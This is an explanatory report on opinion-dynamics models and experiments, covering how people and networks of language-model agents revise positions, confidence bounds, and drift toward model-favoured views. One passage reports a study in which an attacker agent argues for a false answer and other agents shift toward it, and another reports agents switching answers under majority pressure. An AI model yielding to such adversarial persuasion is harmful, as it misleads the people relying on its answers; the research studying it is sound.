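A value cluster has to outlast the conversation that produced it. An agent's position can persist as text in its memory, or it can be part of the model's weights. The two respond differently to what operators do:

| Event | Position stored in memory | Position trained into weights |
|---|---|---|
| A new conversation starts | Returns only if the software loads or fetches the note | Is present from the start |
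| The operator clears the memory | Disappears | Remains |
| The operator switches to another model | The note remains, but the new model may interpret it differently | Disappears, unless the new model has the same tendency |
| The operator sets up another agent | Transfers if the operator copies the note | Transfers if the new agent runs on the same weights |

A position in memory may also affect only some of an agent's work. A search about damaged furniture may not fetch a lenient note about missing parcels, in which case the agent relies on its instructions and training. A general rule in a file that loads at the start of every session is more likely to affect all of the agent's decisions.

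Agents' weights don't change when they read one another's notes, so retrieval alone can create value clusters only through stored text. An operator can find the source of a difference between two groups by running copies of the agents with empty memories and identical instructions. If the difference disappears, it came from the memories or the instructions, and restoring them one at a time shows which. If it remains, the groups probably run on different weights, which could happen if the operator had trained a separate model on each group's notes.

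## Experiments on whether people ignore distant opinions

The confidence bound began as an assumption about how people treat opinions that reach them, whereas search software can keep a distant opinion from reaching an AI agent at all. Researchers have tested the assumption by showing people opinions at different distances from their own and measuring how much they change their minds. Many people do not change their minds at all, but few results show the sharp cut-off in the HK and DW models.

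### The usual experiment and the rival predictions

A participant answers a question with a number, sees another person's answer, and then answers again. The researcher plots the shift between the two answers against d, the distance between the participant's first answer and the other person's. A shift toward the other person counts as positive. Most models of influence then fit the form

shift = k(d) · d

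where k(d) is the share of the distance that the participant closes. In DeGroot's averaging, k is the same at every distance, so the most distant views cause the largest shifts. Under bounded confidence, k is constant up to ε and zero beyond it. A third group of models has k decline gradually, and a fourth has it turn negative at large distances, so that people move away from views they strongly disagree with. With invented values on a scale from 0 to 100, the four predictions look like this:

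| Distance | Constant share (30%) | Cut-off at 30 | Gradual decline | Movement away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 24.0 | 0 | 4.8 | −14.4 |

If every participant ignores opinions beyond a strict cut-off but the cut-offs differ, the average shift still declines gradually, because fewer people respond at each greater distance. It therefore helps to count the participants who do not move at all and check whether their number rises with distance. The next section covers similar tests that researchers have since run on language models.

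### Factual estimates

When a question has a correct answer, another person's estimate is evidence about it, and a very distant estimate may look like a mistake. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants gave an estimate and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, then saw another participant's estimate and confidence and could revise their own. They kept their first answer in 53 percent of cases, chose one between the two in 43 percent, and adopted the other participant's answer in 4 percent.

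Influence was strongest when the two answers were moderately far apart. People whose answers were already close to the other person's mostly kept them and became more confident. Influence weakened when the answers were far apart, but most people still compromised if the other person was much more confident. Moussaïd and colleagues thought people would probably ignore even more distant answers, but had too few such cases to tell. Their results fit a gradual decline in influence better than a strict bound.

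A variant of the experiment did not reproduce this pattern. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, Chacoma and Zanette (2015) asked 85 science and engineering students in Argentina 20 questions. Whether students kept their answer, compromised or adopted the answer they saw depended on confidence and had almost nothing to do with the distance between the two answers. Students who rated their own confidence at the maximum always kept their answer when the one they saw had the minimum rating.

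Part of the disagreement may come from the answers that participants were shown. Moussaïd's participants saw real answers from other people, some of them wildly wrong. Chacoma and Zanette made up answers that were always within 20 percent of the truth and told students that these came from earlier participants. In their experiment, an answer far from a student's own usually meant that the student was wrong by a lot, so the student had less reason to dismiss it.

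*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest of these experiments, with 861 people recruited online. Participants estimated either the percentage of a colour in a picture or the number of items in it, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In the main experiment, groups of six answered three times, seeing the others' previous answers before the second and third rounds. In the colour task, a model in which everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average predicted the final answers with 31 percent less error than assuming that nobody changed their answer. In the counting task, the error was 18 percent lower.

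Vande Kerckhove and colleagues estimated that more than two thirds of their model's error came from people's own inconsistency. In a control experiment, 207 of the participants unknowingly saw some pictures twice, with the other five answers at the same distances from their own, and they did not revise their answers in the same way both times. This leaves limited room for a more complicated rule to do better. The researchers did not test a confidence bound directly.

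### Attitudes and political opinions

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments at the University of Groningen on issues without a correct answer. In the first, 89 sociology students gave opinions from 0 to 100 on 31 issues. Each student then saw one other person's opinion on a selected issue, with no other information about that person, and answered again. They repeated this several times with different issues and people, for 617 exposures in total.

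The shift grew roughly in proportion to the distance. On the curve that Takács and colleagues fitted, a student 20 points from the other person moved about 2 points closer, one 50 points away moved 10, and one 80 points away moved 17. Students who started in exact agreement moved about 4 points away on average, but any change from exact agreement is a move away.

In the second experiment, 100 students from all faculties had 850 interactions in pairs. In some of these, the researchers tried to make the participants dislike each other, for instance by reporting that the partner had behaved selfishly in a game or had sent an insulting message. This lowered the ratings of the partner, but moves away from the partner's opinion were about as rare with the manipulation (9 percent) as without it (7 percent). Without the manipulation, the relationship between distance and opinion change was less linear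 than in the first experiment. Students moved about 5 points at a distance of 20, 7 at 50 and 16 at 80. The most distant opinions still had the largest effect, which would not happen if people ignored opinions beyond a confidence bound.

Takács and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to keep their opinion when the other person's was more distant. In the quarter of cases with the smallest distances, 75 percent did not change their opinion, compared with 50.5 percent in the next quarter and 50.8 percent in the more distant half. If participants had different confidence bounds, this share should have risen with distance. However, the participants were mostly students and could assume that the other person was a student at the same university, which may have made them more open to distant views.

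*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) reports a later experiment in which participants, recruited on Facebook, read arguments from different ideological positions instead of seeing only a number. They gave their opinions before and after reading. Their opinions moved toward the arguments, but less so when the source seemed ideologically distant. Evidence that they moved away was weak and appeared only at very large disagreement. This supports a gradual decline in influence with distance more than a cut-off, and it suggests that people may discount a distant opinion more when they can tell what kind of person holds it.

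Whether people ignore distant views or move away from them matters for efforts to reduce division. In simulations for the same study, each of 50 agents heard only from the agents most similar to it, and the researchers varied how many it heard from. Hearing from more agents could drive the group to opposite ends of the scale if agents moved away from views they strongly disagreed with, but it reduced polarization if they reacted as people had in the experiment.

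People with extreme opinions may also seem to ignore distant views when they are in fact reluctant to change at all. In *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*, Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022) recorded opinions before and after social interaction and found that people with extreme opinions changed much less than people with neutral ones. If opinions are evenly spread from 0 to 100, someone at 0 is on average 50 points from everyone else, while someone at 50 is only 25 points from them. A researcher who looked only at distance could therefore mistake this reluctance for a confidence bound.

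None of these experiments tested whether people changed their values. They measured answers to individual questions, minutes after the first answer.

### What to make of unchanged answers

People may keep their answer because the other view is too distant, because they are sure of their own, or because they are not paying attention. If they keep it equally often at every distance, this only slows agreement. If half the participants move 60 percent of the way toward the other view and the rest don't move, the average shift is the same as if everyone had moved 30 percent of the way.

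Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, used a statistical model in which a person in each case either responds to one source or keeps their opinion, apart from changes unrelated to the source. They fitted the model to 15 datasets, including those of Takács and Vande Kerckhove, and compared a constant share with several other curves by how well each predicted the behaviour of people left out of the fitting.

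In one reanalysed experiment, participants estimated a position on a screen and then saw a suggestion with a stated reliability. When the reliability was 80 percent, people were more likely to keep their estimate if the suggestion was far from it. Once the model treated kept estimates separately, the other responses were best described by people moving a constant share of the distance toward the suggestion. But this finding covers only people who responded to the suggestion, and bounded confidence predicts that people will disregard distant ones.

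Thompson and colleagues also followed the common practice of removing unchanged answers, which made up 56 to 60 percent of the responses in the Takács data. A strict confidence bound predicts that people will not change their answers when they see distant opinions, so the count by Takács and colleagues, which includes unchanged answers, is a more direct test of a cut-off.

### Opinion change outside the laboratory

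Some of the 15 datasets record how people's positions changed in real life. In these datasets, researchers rarely know whose views a person noticed, and averaging over all of that person's contacts can be misleading. Suppose someone at 0.4 has friends at 0.1 and 0.5. If this person listens only to the friend at 0.5 and moves to 0.45, they move toward the only opinion they considered but away from their friends' average of 0.3.

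Thompson and colleagues measured the positions of US Congress members with scores based on voting records, and treated members who had sponsored bills together as contacts. A voting score covers many decisions, so it is closer to a value than an answer to one question is. In a model where each member responded to one colleague at a time, influence weakened with distance in both the Senate and the House, much as under bounded confidence. Averaging over colleagues had hidden this pattern. However, members with similar scores were mostly in the same party and those with distant scores mostly in different parties, so the pattern may reflect party loyalty rather than distance itself.

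Social media data did not consistently support a confidence bound. On Reddit's Change My View forum, people invite others to challenge their opinions. When the model assumed that people respond to one source at a time, it fit the forum data best if they moved a constant share of the way toward the other opinion, however distant it was. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, no curve relating opinion distance to influence predicted changes in political stance noticeably better than random drift.

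Once Thompson and colleagues allowed for attention and large random changes, a curve other than a constant share predicted better on 9 of the 14 datasets excluding VKontakte, up from 5. Several of the differences were tiny. When one of the standard formulas predicted best, including those with a cut-off, the fitted curve was almost always close to a constant share. The data also cannot show that contacts caused the changes, since people with similar positions may react to the same news.

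### Why weak influence at a distance matters

Experiments measure one or two revisions, while the models repeat the same rule for hundreds of rounds, so an influence too small to measure in an experiment can decide a model's outcome. If people adopt a view 80 points from their own once in a thousand times, their average shift is 0.08 points. In the first Takács experiment, individual shifts varied around the fitted curve by about 13 points, so distinguishing 0.08 from zero would take roughly 100,000 responses at that distance. An experiment the size of Takács's cannot establish that distant opinions have no influence.

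In *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016) simulated what happens when agents occasionally take distant opinions into account. With 100 agents and a confidence bound of 0.15, the ordinary HK model produced several permanent clusters. When each agent had a probability of 0.001 per round of including any particular agent outside its bound in its average, clusters still formed, but eventually they all merged.

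This happens for the same reason that even a small share of opposed notes reunited two groups in the previous section. If two clusters of 50 agents are 0.4 apart, each agent includes a distant agent about once in 20 rounds, so about 0.1 percent of the positions it averages come from the other cluster. Both clusters move, so the gap shrinks by about 0.2 percent per round. After roughly 500 rounds it falls below 0.15 and the clusters merge.

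Agents also reach consensus if influence declines gradually with the distance between opinions but never reaches zero. Suppose each of n agents gives every agent a weight of at least w. The group's average then acts like the common pull described earlier, with a strength of n·w, so the distance between the two most extreme agents shrinks by at least a fraction n·w each round. With 100 agents and a minimum weight of 0.0001, the distance shrinks by at least 1 percent per round and halves within 69 rounds.

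Consensus can take much longer to form. In one version tested by Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues, two agents whose opinions were half the scale apart had about a one-in-a-million chance of influencing each other. All 20 simulated populations still reached consensus, after about 30,000 rounds on average. People who discuss an issue a few dozen times would fall far short of that number, but AI agents that exchange notes every minute would complete 30,000 rounds in about three weeks.

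Assuming that people respond to every exchange as they did to the first can also overstate how much they converge. In Vande Kerckhove's colour task, the typical distance from the group's average fell by 24 percent after the first exchange but only by 16 percent after the second. If each later percentage reduction were two thirds of the one before, about 46 percent of the original distance would never disappear. Disagreement would then last even without a confidence bound. If everyone slowed down equally, however, it would not produce clusters, because the opinions would keep their original pattern on a smaller scale.

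Newcomers can maintain clusters even when agents with distant opinions weakly influence each other. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues gave each agent a 10 percent chance per round of switching to a random position, as if a new member had replaced it. Those agents soon joined nearby clusters, which gained members about as fast as they lost them and did not merge permanently. Clusters formed even when all agents started in agreement. The clusters disappeared when the chance of switching was 50 percent. These clusters outlast their members. At 10 percent per round, fewer than half of the original agents remain after seven rounds.

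## Experiments on how language-model agents revise their positions

Even if no search rule filtered what an AI agent read, the agent could have a confidence bound if it gave no weight to messages from agents whose positions were far from its own. Researchers have looked for this by letting language-model agents discuss a topic and recording how their positions change. They have found little sign of a confidence bound, but agents that run on the same model often drift toward the same position.

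### How researchers measure an update rule

In a typical experiment, researchers write a starting position, such as "strongly disagree", into each agent's instructions and ask the agent for a short message. The agent then reads messages from some of the other agents and writes a new one. A separate program, often a second language model, converts each message into a number on a scale. After ten or eighty rounds, the researchers have a record of every agent's position in every round.

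Researchers fit formulas from opinion dynamics to the agents' recorded positions, choosing the weights that make the predicted positions match most closely. A DeGroot fit estimates how much weight agents give to one another, and a Friedkin–Johnsen fit adds a weight for each agent's starting position. In a bounded-confidence fit, one agent's influence on another also depends on the distance between their positions.

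A single revision usually fits several formulas. Suppose an agent at 0.2 reads notes from agents at 0.3 and 0.9 and moves to 0.25. It may have ignored the distant note and averaged its own position with the nearer one, as in the HK model with a bound of 0.3. It may also have used both notes, giving its old position a weight of seven eighths and each note a weight of one sixteenth. Telling these explanations apart requires many revisions, with notes at different distances from the agent's position.

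### Early agents agreed unless the prompt told them not to

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments of this kind, with ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent had a persona with a name, age, occupation and political leaning, and a starting opinion from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its own view. All 15 topics were questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy.

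The agents tended to agree on the accurate answer, whatever their personas. This tendency was stronger for false claims, where the average opinion ended at −1.33, than for true ones, where it ended at 0.52.

Chuang and colleagues then added confirmation bias to the instructions. The weak version made agents more likely to believe information that supported their views. The strong version told them to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The table gives the standard deviation of the final opinions, which was 1.49 at the start, for agents that kept a full record of their conversations:

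| Confirmation bias in the prompt | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

Chuang and colleagues describe the result with strong bias as fragmentation and compare it to earlier simulations. For true claims, however, the agents ended about as far apart as they began, with a standard deviation of 1.52. Standard deviation also does not measure whether they formed clusters. The strong-bias instruction is close to a confidence bound written in words, so this experiment is evidence that GPT-3.5 agents can follow such a rule when told to. Without the instruction, they mostly converged.

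### Little sign of a built-in confidence bound

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, studied which opinions agents accept in multi-round debates. The populations consistently moved toward agreement, and the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". They were more likely to accept an opinion if it was more favourable to the statement under discussion. Fallacies also persuaded them, especially those of relevance and credibility.

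When agents favor one direction on the opinion scale, rather than opinions near their own, the group drifts to that side and does not split. For example, if an agent at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 readily accepts arguments from an agent at 5, but the agent at 5 rarely accepts arguments from the agent at 2, both end up near 5.

In a later experiment, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*) had agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. An agent that hears an argument can accept it and move one step toward the other agent's opinion, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it and stay where it is. With this design, a confidence bound would appear as agents ignoring arguments more often when their opinions are further apart. The two language models in the experiment revised their opinions differently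 on comparable networks, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

The fixed step complicates fitting a curve to such data. An agent that accepts an argument from one step away closes the whole distance, while one that accepts an argument from six steps away closes only a sixth of it. The share of the distance closed therefore falls with distance even if agents accept distant arguments as often as nearby ones.

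Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, made the most direct comparison of formulas for opinion change. They ran groups of 30 agents on three openly available models (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3). The agents posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control and read randomly chosen posts from their contacts. The researchers fitted eight formulas to some of the discussions and tested them on the rest.

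Some of the formulas multiplied each contact's weight by exp(−γd), where d is the distance between the two agents' positions. Distance has no effect when γ is 0, but a large γ leaves distant agents with almost no influence, much like a confidence bound with a soft edge. Adding this factor changed the prediction error by a few percent at most, and it made no measurable difference once the formula also included a common target for all agents.

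This is weak evidence against a confidence bound, because a bound has a visible effect only while agents are far apart. In many of the fits, the common target had a weight of about 0.3 per round. At that rate, two agents who start at opposite ends of the scale, 2 apart, are only 0.34 apart after five rounds even if they ignore each other. Most of the data therefore come from agents who are already close. The estimates of γ ranged from 0 to 75, the highest value Probine and colleagues tried, and in the cases they examined the error hardly changed with γ, because the discussions contained little information about it.

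Probine and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues in which the HK model described single updates well. A first update happens before the agents have converged, so it is a better place to look for a confidence bound. But the HK model with a large ε is ordinary averaging, so a good fit is evidence of a bound only if the estimated ε is small enough to exclude some agents.

The other apparent support for a bound comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. They had a group of five different language models discuss an invented topic, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds, and estimated how much weight each model gave the others. They conclude that agents with extreme positions tended to avoid very different views.

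The estimated weights do not show agents consistently favouring those whose positions are closest to their own. In the DeGroot fit, DeepSeek V3, which started out strongly positive, gave no weight to the agent nearest to it, GPT-4o mini, but 0.76 to the neutral agent and 0.24 to a negative one. In the Friedkin–Johnsen fit, Llama 3.3, which started out strongly negative, gave 0.27 to DeepSeek, the most distant agent, and none to the agent nearest to it. Each fit also estimates at least 20 free weights from a single conversation with 95 recorded revisions, so the individual weights are probably unreliable.

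### Agents drift toward a position their model favours

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 764 experiments and collected more than 1.2 million responses. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or, in some experiments, an OpenAI model. In the standard set-up, 20 agents exchanged messages for 80 rounds about one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each message as for or against the topic, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

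In the main set of 315 experiments, the agents ended close to consensus, with an average standard deviation of 0.083 in their final positions. The DeGroot model predicts that a group will settle at a weighted average of its starting positions, but the typical error of its predictions was 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues used the model only to predict whether an agent would end up for, neutral or against, it was right 32 percent of the time, about as often as a random guess.

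In another 150 experiments, most agents in a group were assigned the same starting view. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, whereas groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was towards being in favour. The topic and the language model affected the outcome more than the agents' assigned starting positions did.

The DeGroot model did closely predict how long disagreement between agents took to halve. In the model, disagreement shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, and that factor depends on who reads whom and how much weight agents give one another.

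A weak common pull, like those in the simulations, could explain both findings. Suppose averaging alone multiplies disagreement by 0.8 per round, so that it halves in 3.1 rounds. Adding a 5 percent pull per round toward a shared target lowers the factor to 0.76 and shortens the halving time only modestly, to 2.5 rounds. Over 80 rounds, however, the same pull removes 98 percent of the distance between the group's starting average and the target.

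Probine and colleagues estimated the pull directly. Adding a common target to the formula reduced the error in the group's average position by up to 88 percent. Adding a weight for each agent's starting position, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, hardly helped. These are their estimates for gun control, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Language model | Own current position | Other agents | Starting position | Common target | Where the target lies |
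|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

If half the Llama agents start at −1 and half at 1, and all read the same mix of posts, then under the formula with these weights they settle at about 0.64 and 0.87. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 2 to 0.23, and both end on the same side of the issue. With Gemma3's weights, the remaining gap is 0.01.

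The Llama agents in this example converge almost without influencing one another. For several combinations of language model and topic, the most accurate formula was one in which agents ignore each other. Agreement at the end of a discussion is therefore poor evidence that the agents persuaded each other. Probine and colleagues add that the shared position the agents move toward may partly reflect their prompts or scoring method as well as training.

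Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated persuasion from bias in discussions between two agents. They ran 1,875 discussions for each of three models, covering every pair of starting opinions from −2 to 2 on climate change, AI safety and the distribution of wealth. The main part of their formula for agent i's change of position in round t is

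shift = α · e^(−t/τ) · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + β · (b − xᵢ)

The first term is the influence of the other agent, which fades at a rate set by τ. The second is a pull of strength β toward b, the position the model tends to take on that topic. Brockers and colleagues added similar terms for a tendency to agree with any statement and for the influence of whoever spoke first.

In Mistral's Mixtral model, the pull toward the favoured position had the largest effect. In DolphinMixtral, a version retrained to remove such biases, the tendency to agree with any statement was strongest. In GPT-4o-mini, the other agent had more influence than any of the biases. The other agent's influence faded quickly in all three models, falling by about 96 percent after the first round in DolphinMixtral.

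Influence that fades so fast would normally leave agents apart. If two agents start 4 apart and each moves a fifth of the way toward the other, the gap falls to 2.4 and then barely changes. The pull toward a shared position can close the remaining gap.

Such a pull is easiest to recognize when a group moves outside its starting range of positions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that neither the DeGroot nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model can produce this movement, and the HK and DW models cannot either. If refund agents all start between 0.4 and 0.6 and end at 0.8, something other than averaging must have moved them.

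Some groups of agents fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model well. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports close fits for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini and a looser one for Mistral-3-14B. In these discussions, an attacker argued for a false answer and the other agents shifted toward it. The model suits this setup because it can represent an attacker who never gives way as an agent fully attached to its starting position. One test fitted the model to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, which is easy if the agents have nearly settled by then.

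### Some agents respond to the size of the majority

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested whether agents respond to how many others disagree, rather than how far apart their opinions are. They told an agent on Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and that a certain share of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The agent then gave a final answer. The experiment covered 45 questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, with each condition repeated 30 times.

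The probability that an agent would switch positions stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini switched even when only a minority of its peers disagreed.

A high threshold can preserve two camps without any confidence bound. If a population divides evenly and every agent knows everyone's position, each faces 50 percent disagreement. That is below Gemini's threshold, so both camps tend to persist. If each agent knows the positions of only ten randomly chosen peers, about 5 percent of agents will by chance get eight or more who disagree with them. Some of these agents will switch, and the population may eventually shift toward one camp. With GPT-4o-mini's lower threshold, an even division would be much less stable.

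### Different models and outside memory can preserve disagreement

If sharing a language model helps agents agree, a population that runs on several models should agree less easily. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared differences between models with differences in role. Across 2,560 runs, 48 agents judged whether medical statements were correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". They then revised their answers for ten rounds after reading summaries of their neighbours' views.

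When all agents ran on the same Llama model, giving them different roles, such as physician or mathematician, made them change their answers more often but had little effect on how many ended up agreeing. In 65 percent of these runs, all agents agreed before reading anything from their neighbours, so assigning roles in the prompt was often not enough to create disagreement.

Savcisens and colleagues then mixed 15 versions of Llama, 14 of them trained further on specialist material such as clinical texts or programming tasks. Mixing models created disagreement, with only about 70 percent of agents supporting the most common answer at the start. This share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over the ten rounds of discussion, leaving a little over a tenth of the agents outside the majority. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining disagreement would last, and a judgement about a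 drug is a belief about a fact rather than a value.

Further training can also change an agent's favoured position, the one it drifts toward. Brockers and colleagues trained five copies of Mixtral on climate messages from Telegram, each on messages with a different level of agreement, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Copies trained on messages with more agreement had higher favoured positions. The favoured positions of the original Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini stayed the same whatever opinion the prompt assigned. Agents with different favoured positions can remain in separate clusters even if they listen to everyone, as the simulations with different pulls showed.

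Instructions are less dependable. Yazici and colleagues found that agents agreed more closely when the prompt specified an averaging rule, even though the rule gave each agent's own previous opinion a weight of 60 or 80 percent, which might seem likely to slow agreement. When the prompt described agents only as open-minded or self-confident, without these numbers, the final standard deviation doubled from 0.083 to 0.165.

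An operator can also take the decision about how far to move away from the language model. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief outside the model as a probability b. One language model puts this belief into words, and another reads the message and estimates how strongly it supports one side, as a number e between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then updates the listener's belief, mainly by the rule

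new b = (1 − η)b + ηe

The step size η is small for stubborn agents and large for open ones. Stubbornness depends on a setting κ, which works like a count of earlier observations supporting the agent's starting belief. The software also gradually discounts newer evidence, so the starting belief keeps some of its weight.

With 20 agents and one invented policy question, changing κ alone changed the outcome. The agents agreed when all of them were open to persuasion, but when some were stubborn they stayed apart, at positions very close to those the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. When Akbar and colleagues stopped the software from discounting evidence, the same group nearly reached consensus despite its stubborn members. The software could also impose a confidence bound by discarding any e too far from b, but Akbar and colleagues did not test this.

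Some of the language models' bias still affected the results, because the models wrote and read the messages. Groups of very open agents started with an average belief of 0.50 and converged on 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

Small misreadings can produce shifts of this size. If listeners always read a message as 0.01 lower than the speaker's belief, the eventual consensus under the full update rule is 0.17 for agents as open as these (κ = 0.1). For stubborn agents (κ = 16), the same error moves the consensus by only 0.002. A group of AI agents can therefore drift in a direction that no agent favours, because each message slightly misrepresents its writer's belief.

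### Newer models may listen more

Most of these experiments used small or older language models. The experiment with the newest models used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but software outside the models determined how far beliefs moved. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

These findings may not hold for newer models. Brockers and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, the most capable of their three models, responded most to the other agent. Probine and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 may have been influenced so little by other agents because it is older, and that more recent training may lead models to give more weight to the current conversation. They add that three models are too few to establish this. If it is true, what agents read will influence newer models more relative to the common pull, and the choice of what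 they read will matter more.

### What a number on a scale says about a value

An agent's stated position can misrepresent its opinion. DolphinMixtral tended to agree with both a statement and its negation, so its answers partly reflected this tendency rather than a view on the topic. Averages can also hide uncertainty. An agent that is equally likely to answer −2 or 2 has the same average position as one that always answers 0. Brockers and colleagues found that DolphinMixtral's neutral averages mostly came from such spread-out answers, while those of Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini came from neutral answers.

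Scoring adds another source of error. He et al. used a program that measures whether a text sounds positive or negative. This works reasonably well when the question is what kind of person Noah is, but an angry message defending a strict refund policy would get a negative score even though it supports the policy.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert came closest to measuring values, because they asked separately about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions. On questions about values, agents were easily persuaded to change a no to a yes but hard to persuade to change a yes to a no. But the questions included "Do you value the benefits of green energy for society?", and an agent gives up nothing by saying yes. A choice between cheaper and cleaner electricity would show its values more clearly.

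These experiments also measured only what agents said during a discussion, not what they did in later tasks. For refund agents, a better test would be to give each one the same hundred doubtful claims before and after it reads other agents' notes, and count how many it grants each time. The second round should be in a new session, with only the agent's saved memory and instructions in context. If two groups still granted clearly different shares of the claims, their positions would have lasted beyond the discussion and affected their conduct, as the definition of a value cluster requires.

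## Experiments in which similarity decides which agents hear each other

In most of the discussions described so far, language-model agents read messages from everyone or from randomly chosen contacts, and many groups moved toward one position. In other experiments, agents read mainly messages from like-minded agents, and in several of these their positions moved further apart. However, a direct comparison with random reading suggests that filtering messages by similarity caused only about half of that movement.

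### Fifty agents who hear only neighbours within half the scale

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed 50 GPT-4o-mini agents in a network and had them discuss a contested topic for 30 simulated days. The example conversations are about euthanasia. Each agent had an age, gender, education level and set of personality traits, and held a position from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour).

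Each day an agent read the opinions of some of its network neighbours, but only those whose positions were at most 2 away from its own. It summarized the day's conversations in a short-term memory, merged that into a long-term memory, and then wrote a new opinion and a new number.

This filter is a wide confidence bound, equivalent to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that bound, evenly spread agents reach consensus in both the HK and DW models if everyone can meet. If positions on the original scale are whole numbers, an agent at 0 can hear all its neighbours, and the filter blocks only about a quarter of all pairs.

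Wang and colleagues used three indices. They call the first polarization, but it is simply the variance of the positions vᵢ of all N agents:

variance = (1/N) · Σ (vᵢ − average position)²

The second, global disagreement, compares each agent with its neighbours:

global disagreement = (1/2N) · Σ (average of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all neighbours j of agent i)

The third measure is neighbour correlation, the correlation between an agent's position and the average position of its neighbours, which runs from −1 to 1. In an echo chamber, variance and neighbour correlation rise while global disagreement falls.

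An example with four agents at −2, −2, 2 and 2 shows why one index is not enough. Their variance is 4, the highest possible on this scale, however they are linked. If each agent is linked only to the one that shares its position, global disagreement is 0 and neighbour correlation is 1. If each is linked only to the two agents on the other side, global disagreement is 8 and neighbour correlation is −1. When links are unrelated to positions, global disagreement roughly equals the variance.

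Wang and colleagues found that variance rose by 0.58 in small-world networks (tight local groups with a few shortcuts between them) and scale-free networks (where a few agents have very many links), and by 0.94 in random networks. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which they ran for comparison, variance fell by more than 0.2 in all three.

Variance did increase, but only modestly. It would rise by about 0.6 if ten of the fifty agents moved from 1 to 2 or from −1 to −2. One agent in the published example made such a move. It began with a balanced view of euthanasia, moderately rejected it by day 3 and strongly rejected it by day 8, after retaining a contact's argument about the inherent value of life in its long-term memory.

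Bounded confidence does not explain this outward movement, because averaging moves agents toward the ones they hear. Wang and colleagues also report that the echo-chamber effect remained when they removed the recommendation rule.

### Half of the rise occurs without the filter

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt this experiment in their own software. EASE stands for environments, agents, simulation engines and evaluation metrics, the parts that the software lets researchers change separately. They averaged five runs per condition. The table gives the change from start to finish:

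| Network | Variance: original / reproduction | Global disagreement: original / reproduction | Neighbour correlation: original / reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.58 / +0.52 | −0.19 / +0.02 | +0.40 / +0.30 |
| Scale-free | +0.58 / +0.59 | −0.47 / −0.36 | +0.67 / +0.58 |
| Random | +0.94 / +0.46 | +0.16 / +0.05 | +0.49 / +0.35 |

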